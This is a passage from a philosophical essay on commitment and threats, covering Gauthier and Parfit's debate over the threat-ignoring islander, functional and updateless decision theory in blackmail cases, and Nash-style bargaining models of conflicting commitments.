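Under principle (A), the islander acts rationally when he refuses the coconut and dies, because when he decided to become a threat-ignorer, he reasonably believed that this would make his life go better. Gauthier later replaced (A) with (B), under which people need not stick to a disposition that they know has failed. Once the islander faces the fatal threat, he no longer has reason to think that becoming a threat-ignorer made his life go better, so he no longer has to act like one.

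Parfit then supposes that the islander would have died some time ago if he had not become a threat-ignorer, perhaps because he would have obeyed an order that proved fatal. The change has made his life go better on the whole, even if the bomb kills him today, so under (B) it is again rational for him to refuse. Parfit can see why someone who has gained from being trustworthy might feel bound to keep promises when doing so becomes a burden, but he sees no sense in dying out of loyalty to a disposition because it was once useful.

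Parfit adds that a rescue party has just landed on the beach, so the islander will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. Without this detail, one might think that death is no great loss to someone who would otherwise be a slave.

The extortion game raises the same problem less dramatically. Suppose a victim's disposition to refuse has deterred one adversary, and then a bound adversary, the last the victim will ever meet, threatens it. If the victim refuses, it loses 10 in total, while a known payer would have lost 12. The disposition has been worth having, so refusing is rational under (B). But the victim keeps the benefit of the first encounter whatever it does now, so by paying it would lose only 6 in total. Gauthier's 1994 account has a similar weakness when it justifies a losing act by the past success of a policy.

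Perhaps the islander should have become a more careful threat-ignorer, who makes an exception for threats of disaster. Gauthier replied that the islander may reasonably have thought any exception would make the disposition less valuable. The threat-fulfiller could go on threatening him with the bomb if he knew that the islander gave in to such threats.

Parfit also uses Gauthier's own standard to argue against (B). The islander would benefit from being the sort of person who loses a disposition once it becomes disastrous. On Gauthier's theory, it is therefore rational for him to try to stop being a threat-ignorer when the rescue party lands. If it would be irrational to keep the disposition, there seems to be no reason why acting on it must be rational.

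The islander might be unable to change back, and nobody can be required to do the impossible. Parfit answers that an act is impossible in the relevant sense only if a person could not do it no matter what he wanted. Only his own disposition prevents the islander from handing over a coconut. If that excused him, and all our acts result from our desires and dispositions, nobody could ever act irrationally.

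Under principle (C), the islander can rationally save his own life. Being a threat-ignorer is no longer good for him, so he has no reason to act like one. The principle also fits what Gauthier said about the robbery, that a short period of insanity was the rational disposition for that situation.

However, (C) undermines Gauthier's defence of promises. Being trustworthy helps people when they are negotiating an agreement, but not always when they have to keep it. Once Gauthier's farmer has had help with his harvest, he would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to avoid helping his neighbour in return. Under (C), that would be rational. Gauthier could reply that people who break promises must always expect to be found out, but this is the old claim that honesty is the best policy, and he set out to offer a new argument.

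For each principle, the table shows whether the islander should refuse the coconut and whether someone should keep a promise he could safely break.

| Principle | Fatal threat, no earlier benefit | Fatal threat, after the disposition saved his life | Promise he could safely break |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) He expected to benefit | Refuse | Refuse | Keep it |
| (B) He has benefited on the whole | Hand it over | Refuse | Keep it |
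| (C) He benefits now | Hand it over | Hand it over | Break it |

Gauthier needs a principle that requires people to keep their promises without requiring them to die over coconuts, and none of the three does so in every case.

### Does a useful belief have to be true?

Gauthier also had a more general argument, which originally began from the standard self-interest theory, on which an act is rational if it has the best expected results for the person who does it. People who accept Gauthier's theory instead do better because they can make sincere promises. The standard theory therefore implies that it is rational to switch to Gauthier's, and from this he concluded that his theory was correct.

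Parfit credits the philosopher Shelly Kagan with an objection to this argument. Gauthier's theory contradicts the standard theory, so if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false. If the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter which theory it would be rational to believe by that theory's test. Either way, the argument doesn't support Gauthier.

Dean thinks this dilemma is false because the two theories conflict only over some choices. Gauthier distinguishes strategic choices, in which other people's behaviour can depend on one's own choice, from parametric choices, in which one's surroundings are fixed. The theories agree about parametric choices, and choosing a disposition can be parametric, since someone can do it alone at home before dealing with anybody. The standard theory could then be right about that choice even if Gauthier's theory is correct overall.

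This may rescue the form of the argument, but it doesn't resolve the coconut example. Once the threat-fulfiller has made his threat, his response is as fixed as a machine's, so the islander's choice looks parametric too. Dean also accepts that answering the dilemma leaves open the larger question of why it should count against a theory that people do worse by following it.

Gauthier later dropped the standard theory as a starting point and argued directly that people's lives go better if they accept his view. Parfit replies that a belief can be useful even if it is false. Gauthier himself had imagined a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality, and had agreed that those beliefs would still be false. Parfit's demon rewards the belief that people act rationally only if they are called Bertie and are wearing a pink bow tie. Even without demons, one person might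 benefit from a belief about rationality and another from its opposite, but the two beliefs can't both be true.

Useful beliefs are also hard to acquire on purpose. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines someone with a fatal illness who pays a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy. The hypnotist must also make him forget the visit, or the patient will know the belief is false. A victim who wanted to believe that refusing is always rational, just because the belief would deter extortioners, would have the same difficulty.

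Gauthier's best answer is the one he gave about the farmer, that beliefs have to be true but ways of deliberating have no such standard. But he then has to explain why a neighbour's help with the harvest shows something about rationality when the demon's rewards do not. A defender could say that the demon rewards people for what they believe, whatever they then do, while the neighbour helps because of what he expects the farmer to do. This difference is real, and some decision theories that evaluate whole policies use it, but it does not show that the farmer should return the help once he has received it.

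### Are the acts part of the policy?

In his exchange with Lewis about deterrence, Gauthier said that nobody could consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it required. Parfit denies that the policy requires the acts. A threat-ignorer's disposition protects him because the other person can see it. If refusing the coconut made the policy succeed, refusing would be good for the islander, and its rationality would not be in dispute. Parfit calls such acts "merely the unwelcome side-effects" of a useful disposition. We can be glad that someone has the disposition while knowing that some of the acts it leads to will be irrational.

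Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* gives the example of Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books should be as good as possible. She often works until she is exhausted and depressed. She thinks it is irrational to work so hard, because she believes that only the quality of her experience matters to her interests. She could work less if she cared less about her books, but then her work would bore her and her life would be worse. She accepts the overwork as a consequence of a desire that is good for her on the whole.

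The description fits Kate and the man with the drug well, but it fits less well when someone, like the farmer, has to acquire a disposition just by deciding how to act. As Gauthier puts it, whether a later act would be rational can affect which earlier acts are possible. Parfit accepts that people may find it hard to become disposed to do what they think irrational, and that they might need drugs, hypnosis or a false belief. He doesn't think this difficulty makes the later act rational. But if a clear-headed victim agrees with Parfit, an adversary that can read the victim's mind will expect it to pay once the threat is real.

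Gauthier's deeper complaint is that our reasons are supposed to come from our aims. If someone wants her life to go as well as possible, and successfully acts on her reasons, it would be strange if she had to expect a worse life as a result. Parfit answers that the standard theory does not require anyone to remain a straightforward maximiser, because anyone who would benefit from a different disposition has reason to acquire it. If she keeps her old disposition and her life goes worse, the theory is not at fault, just as a doctor who advises a patient to move to a healthier climate is not to blame if the patient stays and dies.

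It follows that, by the standard theory, some people can't avoid acting irrationally, because they either fail to acquire a useful disposition or acquire it and later act on it when they shouldn't. Parfit also accepts this about the man facing the robber, who would be irrational not to take the drug and can't avoid acting irrationally once he has taken it.

Others might say that the farmer who harvests alone is doing as well as a rational person in his position can, even though he would do better if he were a talented liar or cared about his neighbour. Gauthier denies that being rational limits what the farmer can do in the way that having no talent for lying does. A rational person can do anything that other people with her abilities can do, and uses her reasons to choose among these acts. If choosing well by those reasons leaves her worse off by her own aim, Gauthier thinks we have misunderstood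 what her reasons are.

This is a good reply to anyone who simply accepts the farmer's loss. It has less force against Parfit, who thinks that the farmer should change his disposition if he can. Parfit also notes that sound reasoning could leave people worse off if someone rewarded bad reasoning. Gauthier thought that no theory could avoid this. Parfit says that a theory could easily avoid it by counting any reasoning as rational when it benefits the reasoner, but that crazy reasoning would still be crazy. So the fact that rational people sometimes lose out is not enough to show that our standard of rationality is wrong.

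Parfit is more convincing than Gauthier about the coconut, because once the threat has been made, nothing the islander does can restore the protection he wanted his disposition to give him. Gauthier's case is stronger for promises, because someone who keeps a promise has usually received what he made it for, and even after keeping it is better off than if nobody had trusted him.

### Changing what one wants

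MacIntosh (1989, *Two Gauthiers?*) thinks both sides have overlooked what a new disposition might consist of. The disposition might be a mechanism, such as a strong habit or a compulsion produced by hypnosis, that makes the person cooperate regardless of what she wants at the time. Or it might be a new preference, so that she cooperates because she now wants to.

Neither a mechanism nor a new preference gives Gauthier everything he wanted. He wanted people to keep agreements voluntarily, even when breaking them would better satisfy their preferences. A person controlled by a mechanism does not act voluntarily. *Retaliation Rationalized* (MacIntosh 1991) compares such mechanisms to doomsday machines inside people's heads. A person with a new preference for cooperating does act voluntarily, but cooperating is now what best satisfies her preferences.

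If the disposition leaves the old preferences as they were, Gauthier's principle also seems to undermine itself. The farmer does best by being disposed to return his neighbour's help until the neighbour has helped with the harvest, and by being disposed to cheat after that. If it is rational to act on whichever disposition it is best to have, he should switch dispositions once he has been helped, and then cheat. Mark Vorobej made the same objection about nuclear deterrence, since the best disposition to have after an attack is one that does not lead to retaliation.

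Making the disposition permanent would stop the farmer from switching, but MacIntosh argues that this makes the principle incoherent, because it would be rational for the farmer to act now to make switching impossible, and also rational for him to switch later.

MacIntosh holds that the best disposition changes once an attack has happened, because a disposition to retaliate might prevent an attack beforehand but can only add to the harm afterward. Dean, replying to this kind of objection, finds it perverse to say that a policy becomes the wrong one just because the situation it was meant for has arrived. Both descriptions are accurate, but Dean judges the policy by everything it was adopted to do, while MacIntosh judges it by what it can still do. Their exchange therefore repeats the disagreement between Gauthier and Parfit without resolving it.

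MacIntosh himself proposes that the agent should change its preferences. He says it is rational to have a set of preferences only if having a different set would not satisfy the original set better. If a different set would, the agent should adopt it and then do whatever best satisfies the new preferences. The agent maximises both when it changes its preferences and when it acts on the new ones, so it never has to choose against what it currently wants.

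In the prisoner's dilemma above, a person could come to care about cooperating with people who share this preference. If this adds more than 2 to the 3 she gets from mutual cooperation, she will prefer it to the 5 she could get by defecting. Two people who make this change each get 3 by their original payoffs, instead of 1. In the extortion game, a victim that comes to dislike paying strongly enough will prefer to refuse, as a sufficiently angry victim does. MacIntosh applies the same reasoning to an agent that threatens nuclear retaliation, and concludes that both the threat and the retaliation can be rational.

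Under the proposal, the victim also has no reason to switch back. Suppose the victim has come to count payment as a loss of 12, and a bound adversary threatens to impose a loss of 10. If the victim gave up its new dislike of paying, it would pay, and by its present preferences that is worse than suffering the threatened loss.

Many philosophers would call it bad faith to change one's aims because the change is useful. MacIntosh argues that this view leads to contradictions. It at least has a strange result in cases like Kavka's, since it implies that someone who wanted above all to minimize harm could not rationally make the change that would best achieve this.

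But preference change does not cover all of Parfit's cases. The man who takes the drug burns his manuscripts while still wanting to preserve them, so his acts are irrational on MacIntosh's account too, and Parfit's counterexample to Gauthier still stands.

The islander's case is more difficult. If he has come to prefer death to giving in, then refusing the coconut is what he most wants to do, and MacIntosh can call it rational. Parfit would say that refusing is still disastrous for the islander. In a note to *Bombs and Coconuts*, Parfit says that he is discussing people's interests, while Gauthier's theory is about their considered preferences, but he assumes that the two coincide in all his examples. They no longer coincide once the islander has changed what he wants. The dispute is then about whether acting rationally means satisfying one's present preferences or doing what is good for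 oneself, rather than about whether the islander should act against his preferences.

The answer doesn't matter to an unscrupulous adversary, which only wants to know whether the victim will pay. A victim that changes its preferences won't be tempted to give in at the last moment, but few people can start to loathe something just by deciding to. The change also doesn't reduce the harm of refusing a bound adversary. Judged by its original preferences, the victim still loses 10 instead of 6, so the change is worth making only if it deters as many threats as a binding device would.

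## Is there a way of deciding that makes binding unnecessary?

Schelling's negotiators need binding devices, and Parfit's islander needs a new disposition, because each wants to rule out an option he expects to have later. Some decision theorists think the problem is how such agents choose. They have proposed rules under which an agent would refuse an extortioner even after receiving the threat, without having bound itself beforehand.

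The debate involves four rules for choosing.

- Causal decision theory: choose the act that will cause the best results on average.
- Evidential decision theory: choose the act that it would be the best news to learn you had done.
- Functional decision theory: treat your decision as the output of a fixed procedure, and choose the output with the best results, counting its effects wherever someone else runs or accurately models that procedure.
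- Updateless decision theory: work out which complete plan looked best before you learnt anything about your situation, and do what that plan prescribes for the situation you are in.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses Newcomb's problem to distinguish evidential, causal and functional decision theory. An agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. An evidential agent takes one box, because she expects $990,000 from taking one and $11,000 from taking both. A causal agent takes both, because the closed box is already full or empty and the open one adds $1,000 either way. A functional agent takes one box, because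 the predictor's model of the agent follows the same decision procedure as the agent and so reaches the same answer.

Functional and evidential agents decide differently when a correlation does not come from anyone's prediction. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. An evidential agent refrains, since smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. A functional agent smokes, because the lesion does not model her decision.

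Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. It compares whole plans, as does the version of functional decision theory that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, so the two theories usually agree.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

An agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city only if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver cannot make her pay, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000.

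Once a causal agent reaches the city, paying no longer benefits her, so she won't pay. She can foresee this in the desert, which makes her promise a lie, and the driver will probably detect it. On average she loses $990,000. If she could bind herself to pay, the driver would believe her 99% of the time, and her average loss would be 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. She would therefore pay up to about $979,000 for a binding device.

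An evidential agent has the same difficulty. In the city, she already knows that she has survived, so if she learned that she had paid, she would learn only that she was $1,000 poorer.

An agent who chooses between plans compares the same two averages, picks the plan of paying, and follows it when she reaches the cash machine. Her promise is sincere, so she needs no binding device. This resembles resolute choice, but a resolute chooser follows a plan she actually adopted, whereas an updateless agent follows the plan she would have chosen, even if she first considered it when she reached the city.

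### Blackmail by someone who has read the code

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applies these ideas to extortion. The agent in the paper is a program that trades on the stock market, so an adversary can predict what it will do by reading its code.

In the basic case, a researcher obtains the agent's code and writes a virus that would crash the market, costing the researcher and the agent $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and only a payment of $100 million from the agent can stop it. The researcher is cautious, predicts the agent perfectly, and releases the virus only if the agent would pay. A causal agent that finds the virus already released pays, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

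A causal agent that foresees this can rewrite itself to refuse, provided the researcher has not yet taken its code. The researcher will then read that the agent refuses and leave it alone. Because the rewriting causes this good result, causal decision theory recommends it.

Soares and Fallenstein then change the order of events in a case they call retro-blackmail. The researcher already has the agent's original code. The agent knows this and can still modify itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher anticipates this and uses the original code to predict whether the agent would modify itself and whether it would end up paying.

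It would clearly be good to be an agent that modifies itself here, but a causal agent declines. It reasons that the researcher's decision depends on the copy, and that nothing it does now can affect what the copy does. If the copy refuses, there will be no virus whatever the agent does, and if the copy pays, the virus will come and the agent will want to be free to pay. Suppose the agent thinks the copy will pay with probability *r*. It expects to lose $100*r* million if it leaves itself alone and $150*r* million if it modifies itself, so the modification can only hurt. An agent certain that its copy would pay would give up to $49 million to avoid the change. The researcher finds the same reasoning in the original code and releases the virus.

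A causal agent therefore improves itself only partly. It will change how it responds to predictions people make from its modified code, because the change can influence them, but not how it responds to predictions based on earlier copies. Similarly, a causal agent that expects to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself would rewrite itself to cooperate before the copying, since both versions would then cooperate. After the copying it would not, because it regards the other version's choice as independent of its own. Comparing whole plans instead of single acts isn't enough either. A causal agent that did so would refuse to pay in the basic case but would still pay in retro-blackmail.

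Soares and Fallenstein say that evidential theory is unstable for similar reasons. They do not work through an example of self-modification, but one of their cases shows how an evidential agent's advice to itself can change. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is real and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains all this and asks for the money.

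An evidential agent that receives the message pays, because paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. But an agent that would pay loses $100 million when there is no scandal and $150 million when there is one, for an average loss of $100.2 million. An agent that would refuse loses an average of only $0.6 million, the expected cost of a scandal, which both agents face anyway. Before any message arrived, an evidential agent would have been glad to learn that it was going to refuse.

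### When does refusing prevent the threat?

An updateless agent in the retro-blackmail case considers what would happen if its decision procedure led it to refuse. The copy the researcher studies would refuse too, so there would be no virus and no loss. If its procedure led it to pay, it would lose $100 million. It therefore refuses, without needing to modify itself first.

This protection depends on the adversary acting on a prediction. Suppose an adversary in the extortion game has bound itself to punish refusal, but threatens only victims it predicts will pay. If its predictions are right with probability *t*, a victim whose policy is to pay loses 6*t* on average, and one whose policy is to refuse loses 10(1 − *t*). Refusing is better when *t* is above 5/8. Against a worse predictor, or an adversary that threatens everyone, a functional agent pays, so an adversary that convincingly pretends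 to ignore predictions can still extort money from it.

### Acts known to be disastrous

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory recommends refusing to pay a blackmailer even after the threat has arrived. In his example, someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, but not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the victim will never be in such a situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. He considers it irrelevant that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, because this victim is already being blackmailed.

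Whether a functional agent pays depends heavily on how reliable the blackmailer is. Suppose ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and the blackmailer wrongly threatens one refuser in a thousand. A policy of refusing then costs $1,000 on average, and a policy of paying costs about $1, so a functional agent pays. She refuses only if the blackmailer's error rate is below about one in a million. An agent who refuses will therefore rarely face ruin, but that doesn't answer Schwarz, who asks what she should do if she does face it.

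MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, gives a more extreme case, called Bomb. The last person in the universe must take one of two boxes. Taking Right costs $100, and taking Left sets off a bomb that will burn him to death. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left because she simulated him and predicted that he would take Right. If she had predicted Left, she would not have put a bomb there. Her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and she has left a note explaining all this. According to MacAskill, functional decision theory tells him to take Left and burn. MacAskill thinks any decision theory should tell someone who is certain what each option will bring to take the one that is best for him, and this advice breaks that principle.

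Abram Demski, who works on updateless theory and commented on MacAskill's essay, accepts the verdict. He judges a policy by the odds before anyone knows what the predictor did. Taking Right costs $100 almost every time, while taking Left is free and kills the man only in one case in a trillion trillion, so Left is the better policy unless death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. On Demski's view, the man facing the bomb is like a gambler who loses a bet at overwhelmingly good odds and then complains that the bet was foolish.

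The comparison with gambling is imperfect because a gambler who has lost usually has no further choice to make, whereas the man can still save his life for $100. Demski has shown that taking Left belongs to the best policy. MacAskill could grant this, as Parfit granted that becoming a threat-ignorer was rational.

Another reply to MacAskill's essay argues that the case is ambiguous about what the simulated man saw. If he saw an empty box, the bomb in front of the real man means that the predictor has made her rare mistake, and updateless theory allows the real man to take Right. If the simulated man also saw a bomb, the man choosing can't tell whether he is real or simulated, and taking Left might save the real man $100. But someone who cares only about himself, and not about his copies, would still take Right, and updateless theory cannot represent that kind of selfishness. The reply concludes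 that the objection has some force for human beings, though perhaps not for an AI, which need not have such values.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a June 2026 essay, rejects the appeal to simulations because one can stipulate that the simulation is not conscious and that the man knows he is conscious. It adds a case in which a predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those he predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later. Functional decision theory implies that a person who wakes should eventually cut off the leg, even though he is already awake.

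As in Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent here has already received a benefit that depended on a prediction, and must now decide whether to do the costly thing predicted. Yet many people would pay the driver but keep the leg. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly compare the hitchhiker with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, and suggest that people are influenced by the moral overtones of cheating someone who saved their life. If so, the hitchhiker is weaker evidence for functional theory than it first appears, because gratitude and honesty could explain why paying seems right.

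### Does faring better show that a theory is right?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue for functional decision theory mainly from its results. Agents who follow it leave the desert alive and usually come out of Newcomb's problem rich. They argue that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed the theory, so it would be strange if some other theory were the correct account of rationality. They also argue that if it is rational to precommit to an act, it is rational to behave predictably as though one had.

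Schwarz replies that which theory does better depends on how one measures success. Among people already facing blackmail, those who follow causal decision theory do much better. Those who follow functional decision theory do better only if one also counts the blackmail they avoid. He agrees that an engineer designing an agent for a whole lifetime should count it, but says this still does not guarantee that functional agents do better, because somebody might set out to punish them.

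Yudkowsky and Soares exclude that sort of case as unfair. Anyone can invent a predictor who rewards people for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, but we would learn nothing about rationality from it. They say Newcomb's predictor rewards people for what they will choose, however they reach that choice. MacAskill objects that they have not defined the class of fair problems, and that defenders of causal decision theory dispute who does best even in the standard problems.

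In another of Schwarz's cases, nobody is punished for the theory they follow. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional theory. If following the theory meant not having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under functional theory he should have children, and he has a worse life than a causal agent would in his position.

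Demski thinks functional decision theory has an advantage over causal decision theory. A causal agent choosing how to make future decisions would often replace its theory with something closer to functional theory, while a functional agent would keep its own. The retro-blackmail case limits the first part of this claim, since a causal agent would adopt the new theory only for predictions made after the change. Parfit would add that a theory isn't false just because it implies that people should stop following it.

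MacAskill suggests applying causal decision theory separately to acts and to kinds of person. It might be best to be the kind of person who refuses blackmailers, even though the best act once blackmail has started is to pay. Schwarz suggests changing what the agent wants. A causal agent proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse without needing a new decision theory, as an angry victim does in the extortion game.

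The argument from results is persuasive for someone designing an agent, or choosing a disposition, before any adversary has made its prediction. Even Schwarz accepts that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes by following functional decision theory. The argument is much less persuasive about what a victim has reason to do once threatened, because it works only if benefits the victim can no longer affect should count in favour of refusing.

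### Whose prediction counts?

Functional theory also needs an account of when someone else's prediction depends on the agent's decision procedure. To compare her options, a functional agent has to imagine that a fixed mathematical procedure gave a different output, which is like imagining that 6288 + 1048 did not equal 7336. Schwarz points out that anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so it is unclear what the agent should imagine. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no satisfactory account, but consider the problem technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about claims that may turn out to be impossible. Demski calls the difficulty grave, though he thinks causal theory will eventually face it too.

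This uncertainty matters in practice because few adversaries run simulations. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. She isn't modelling anyone's reasoning, so under functional theory her prediction seems to be merely correlated with the choice, like the lesion. A kidnapper who picks hostages by nationality isn't modelling a particular family's reasoning either, so functional theory might imply that the family should pay, even if he chose the nationality because such families usually pay. Demski replies that members of a group may share some reasoning, which would link one person's decision to the group's behaviour, but he accepts that the link would be weak.

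The 2026 essay sharpens the problem. Suppose one predictor examines a gene and another runs a simulation, and the two always make the same predictions. Functional theory implies that an agent should take both boxes if the money depends on the gene test, but only one if it depends on the simulation. It is hard to see why the choice of test should matter to her when the two never disagree.

### One commitment in place of many

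Defenders of FDT often think that critics have misunderstood the cases, as the title of an August 2025 post suggests: *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, which appeared nine days after the critical essay of June 2026, is more conciliatory. It proposes that functional theorists stop describing their view as a theory of rational choice. Everyone agrees that it is good to precommit against a blackmailer who predicts what people will do. A person could therefore make one general commitment, as early as possible, to do whatever it would have been good to precommit to.

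Such a person acts almost exactly as functional theory recommends, but can admit that some of the acts are irrational when the time comes. The essay imagines someone facing the bomb who weeps, reaches for the safe box, and finally takes the other out of loyalty to his past self. It leaves open whether a real person could keep the commitment with his life at stake. It also argues that people needn't worry about retro-blackmail, since nobody has been predicting their earlier selves accurately enough. The essay does not fully accept this framing and treats the original theory as closer to the truth.

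This proposal is close to Parfit's "rational irrationality", but it still requires binding. The agent binds itself once, by a mental act, and has to hope that the commitment holds under pressure. A human victim still has to convince the adversary that the commitment is real.

### Threats and offers

An agent that ignored anyone whose treatment of it depended on what it did would die in the desert, because the driver's offer also amounts to "pay or I leave you to die." To tell threats from offers, an agent needs a baseline, which is what would happen if the other side could not influence the agent.

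| Case | Baseline | If the agent complies | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion game | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | −1,000,000 | −1,000 | −1,000,000 |

A victim who refuses the extortioner would end up below the baseline if the threat were carried out. Someone who refuses the driver's offer stays at the baseline, and someone who accepts it ends up far above. An agent could therefore aim to ignore any proposal where refusing would leave it below the baseline, and consider the rest on their merits.

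Baselines are often hard to establish. Suppose a blackmailer could sell a secret to a newspaper for $5,000. She would sell it even if she couldn't reach the victim, so when she asks the victim for $6,000 to keep quiet, she is offering to sell her silence. A blackmailer with no buyer might use the same words to make a threat. If victims pay only people who have a buyer, an unscrupulous adversary will invent or find one.

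The adversary can also do the harm before making the proposal. Once a ransomware gang has encrypted a company's files, the key it offers is valuable to the company, but only because the gang first made the company worse off in order to get paid. The baseline therefore has to be the company's situation before the gang did anything in the hope of payment. A functional agent would ask whether the gang would have attacked a company that it expected to refuse. If the gang attacks every computer with a known weakness, it may have attacked anyway, and buying the key may then be the better policy.

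Some bargains have no obvious baseline. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Vladimir Slepnev, in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Suppose one player is certain to write 9. The other player's chance to collect $1 is a gift compared with getting nothing, but compared with an equal split it is a demand for $4, backed by a threat to leave both with nothing. The payoffs don't settle which comparison is right, so a player who wants to resist threats must first decide what would be fair.

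### First beliefs and stubborn opponents

In Soares and Fallenstein's version of the number game, a human plays against an updateless agent that can simulate him completely. He doesn't understand how the agent works but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. He writes 9, confident that the agent will predict this and adapt. It does, and writes 1. The agent loses despite being the better predictor, because it bases its choice on the human's, and his doesn't depend on what it will do. Soares and Fallenstein find this result uncomfortable and do not claim to have solved the problem.

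An updateless agent could have had a policy of writing 5 whatever its opponent wrote. Whether that is a good policy depends on why opponents write 9. If they do it because they expect the agent to give way, the policy would stop them. If they would do it anyway, the agent loses $1 each time. An updateless agent judges which is the case by the beliefs it started with, and critics of updateless decision theory argue that those beliefs may be badly wrong.

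The same problem arises in the extortion game. Suppose the victim meets adversaries that have visibly bound themselves to punish refusal. A share *g* of them would have bound themselves whatever they expected the victim to do, and the rest did so only because they predicted the victim would pay. A victim known to refuse would meet only the first group, so refusing is the better policy when *g* is below 0.6, the same limit as for a binding device.

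If the victim initially believes *g* is 0.8, it pays, and every adversary that can predict this has a reason to become stubborn. If the victim initially believes *g* is 0.2 when it is really 0.9, it refuses and loses 9 on average instead of 6. An ordinary agent would learn that these adversaries persist and start paying, but an updateless agent would start paying only if its original plan allowed for it.

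A defender can reply that a sensible plan would allow for learning. For example, the victim might plan to start paying if threats kept coming despite its refusals. But an adversary that could read this plan might profit by persisting until the victim paid, so the plan is worth adopting only if such adversaries are rare. The victim must also rely on its first beliefs to judge how rare they are.

An updateless agent therefore never wants to bind itself, but only because it already acts as if it had bound itself at the beginning, when it knew least. How well it is protected against stubborn opponents depends on whether it started with roughly the right view of why they are stubborn. If two players both started with the human's confidence in the number game, each would write 9 and neither would get anything.

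## What happens when both sides can bind themselves?

The two confident players in the number game each write 9 and get nothing. The buyer and seller who each swear to a price before the other's letter arrives do no better. In both cases, each side's commitment would have worked if the other side had not also committed. Economists have tried to work out how often this should happen to rational people.

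### Demands that don't fit together

The usual starting point is John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), a theory of how two people should divide the gains from an agreement. Nash assumed that both are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and familiar with each other's preferences. He looked for an agreement that wastes nothing and treats the two sides alike when their positions are alike. It also should not depend on the scale used to measure either side's payoffs, or change when someone removes alternatives the parties would not have chosen. The only agreement that meets all four conditions maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what they would get without an agreement.

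This theory takes the result of disagreement as given. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash let the players choose it.

1. Each player picks a threat, which is what they will do if there is no agreement.
2. Each learns the other's threat.
3. Both demand a payoff at the same time.
4. If some agreement gives both players what they demand, they get it. Otherwise both carry out their threats.

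Nash assumed that the players have to stick to their threats and demands. Suppose two players can share 100, and both get 0 if they disagree. They split it equally. If the first player can threaten the harm from the extortion game, she would lose 3 and the other player would lose 10 if they disagreed. Agreement is then worth 113 more in total than disagreement, and each gets half of that gain. She ends with −3 + 56.5 = 53.5, and he ends with 46.5. A threat helps in this game only if it would hurt the other side more than the threatener. If he can also make an equally damaging threat, each would lose 13 by disagreeing, and they again get 50 each.

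The third step has many equilibria, because a player who expects the other to demand 70 does best to demand 30. Nash chose among them by making the players slightly unsure which demands are compatible. As that uncertainty shrinks, their demands approach the agreement with the largest product of gains. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, justify the choice more firmly by developing a suggestion Nash made but did not pursue. They also note that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in a repeated game with contracts than in Nash's single encounter.

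Nash's players always reach agreement. In *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining* (1982), the economist Vincent Crawford explained how rational people could fail to agree. Each bargainer decides whether to try to commit to a demand, without knowing what the other is doing. Each then privately learns how much they would lose by backing down. If both have demanded a lot and both would lose too much by backing down, there is no deal. Each may still have been right to try to commit, since the other might have stayed uncommitted or had little to lose by backing down.

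Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen simplified this model in *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (2008). Two players divide 100. Each can stay flexible or pay a small cost to try to commit to a demand. Each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a player whose attempt fails stays flexible. A flexible player accepts whatever a committed opponent leaves. In this illustration, two flexible players split the 100 equally.

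Committing to half or less is pointless, because a flexible player does at least as well and saves the cost. Both players can work this out, so each expects the other to commit only to more than half, and any two successful commitments will therefore clash. A smaller demand above half is just as likely to clash as a larger one and earns less when there is no clash, so a player who tries to commit demands the whole 100. The table shows a player's average payoff when *q* is 0.8 and an attempt costs 1.

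| | Opponent stays flexible | Opponent tries to commit |
|---|---|---|
| Stay flexible | 50 | 10 |
| Try to commit | 89 | 17 |

Each side does better by trying to bind itself, whatever the other does, so both try. They clash 64% of the time and average 17 each, instead of the 50 each they could have had. Ellingsen and Miettinen proved that when *q* is below 1 and the cost is low enough, both sides trying is the only outcome left after players rule out plans that are always worse than some other plan. Conflict then has probability *q*².

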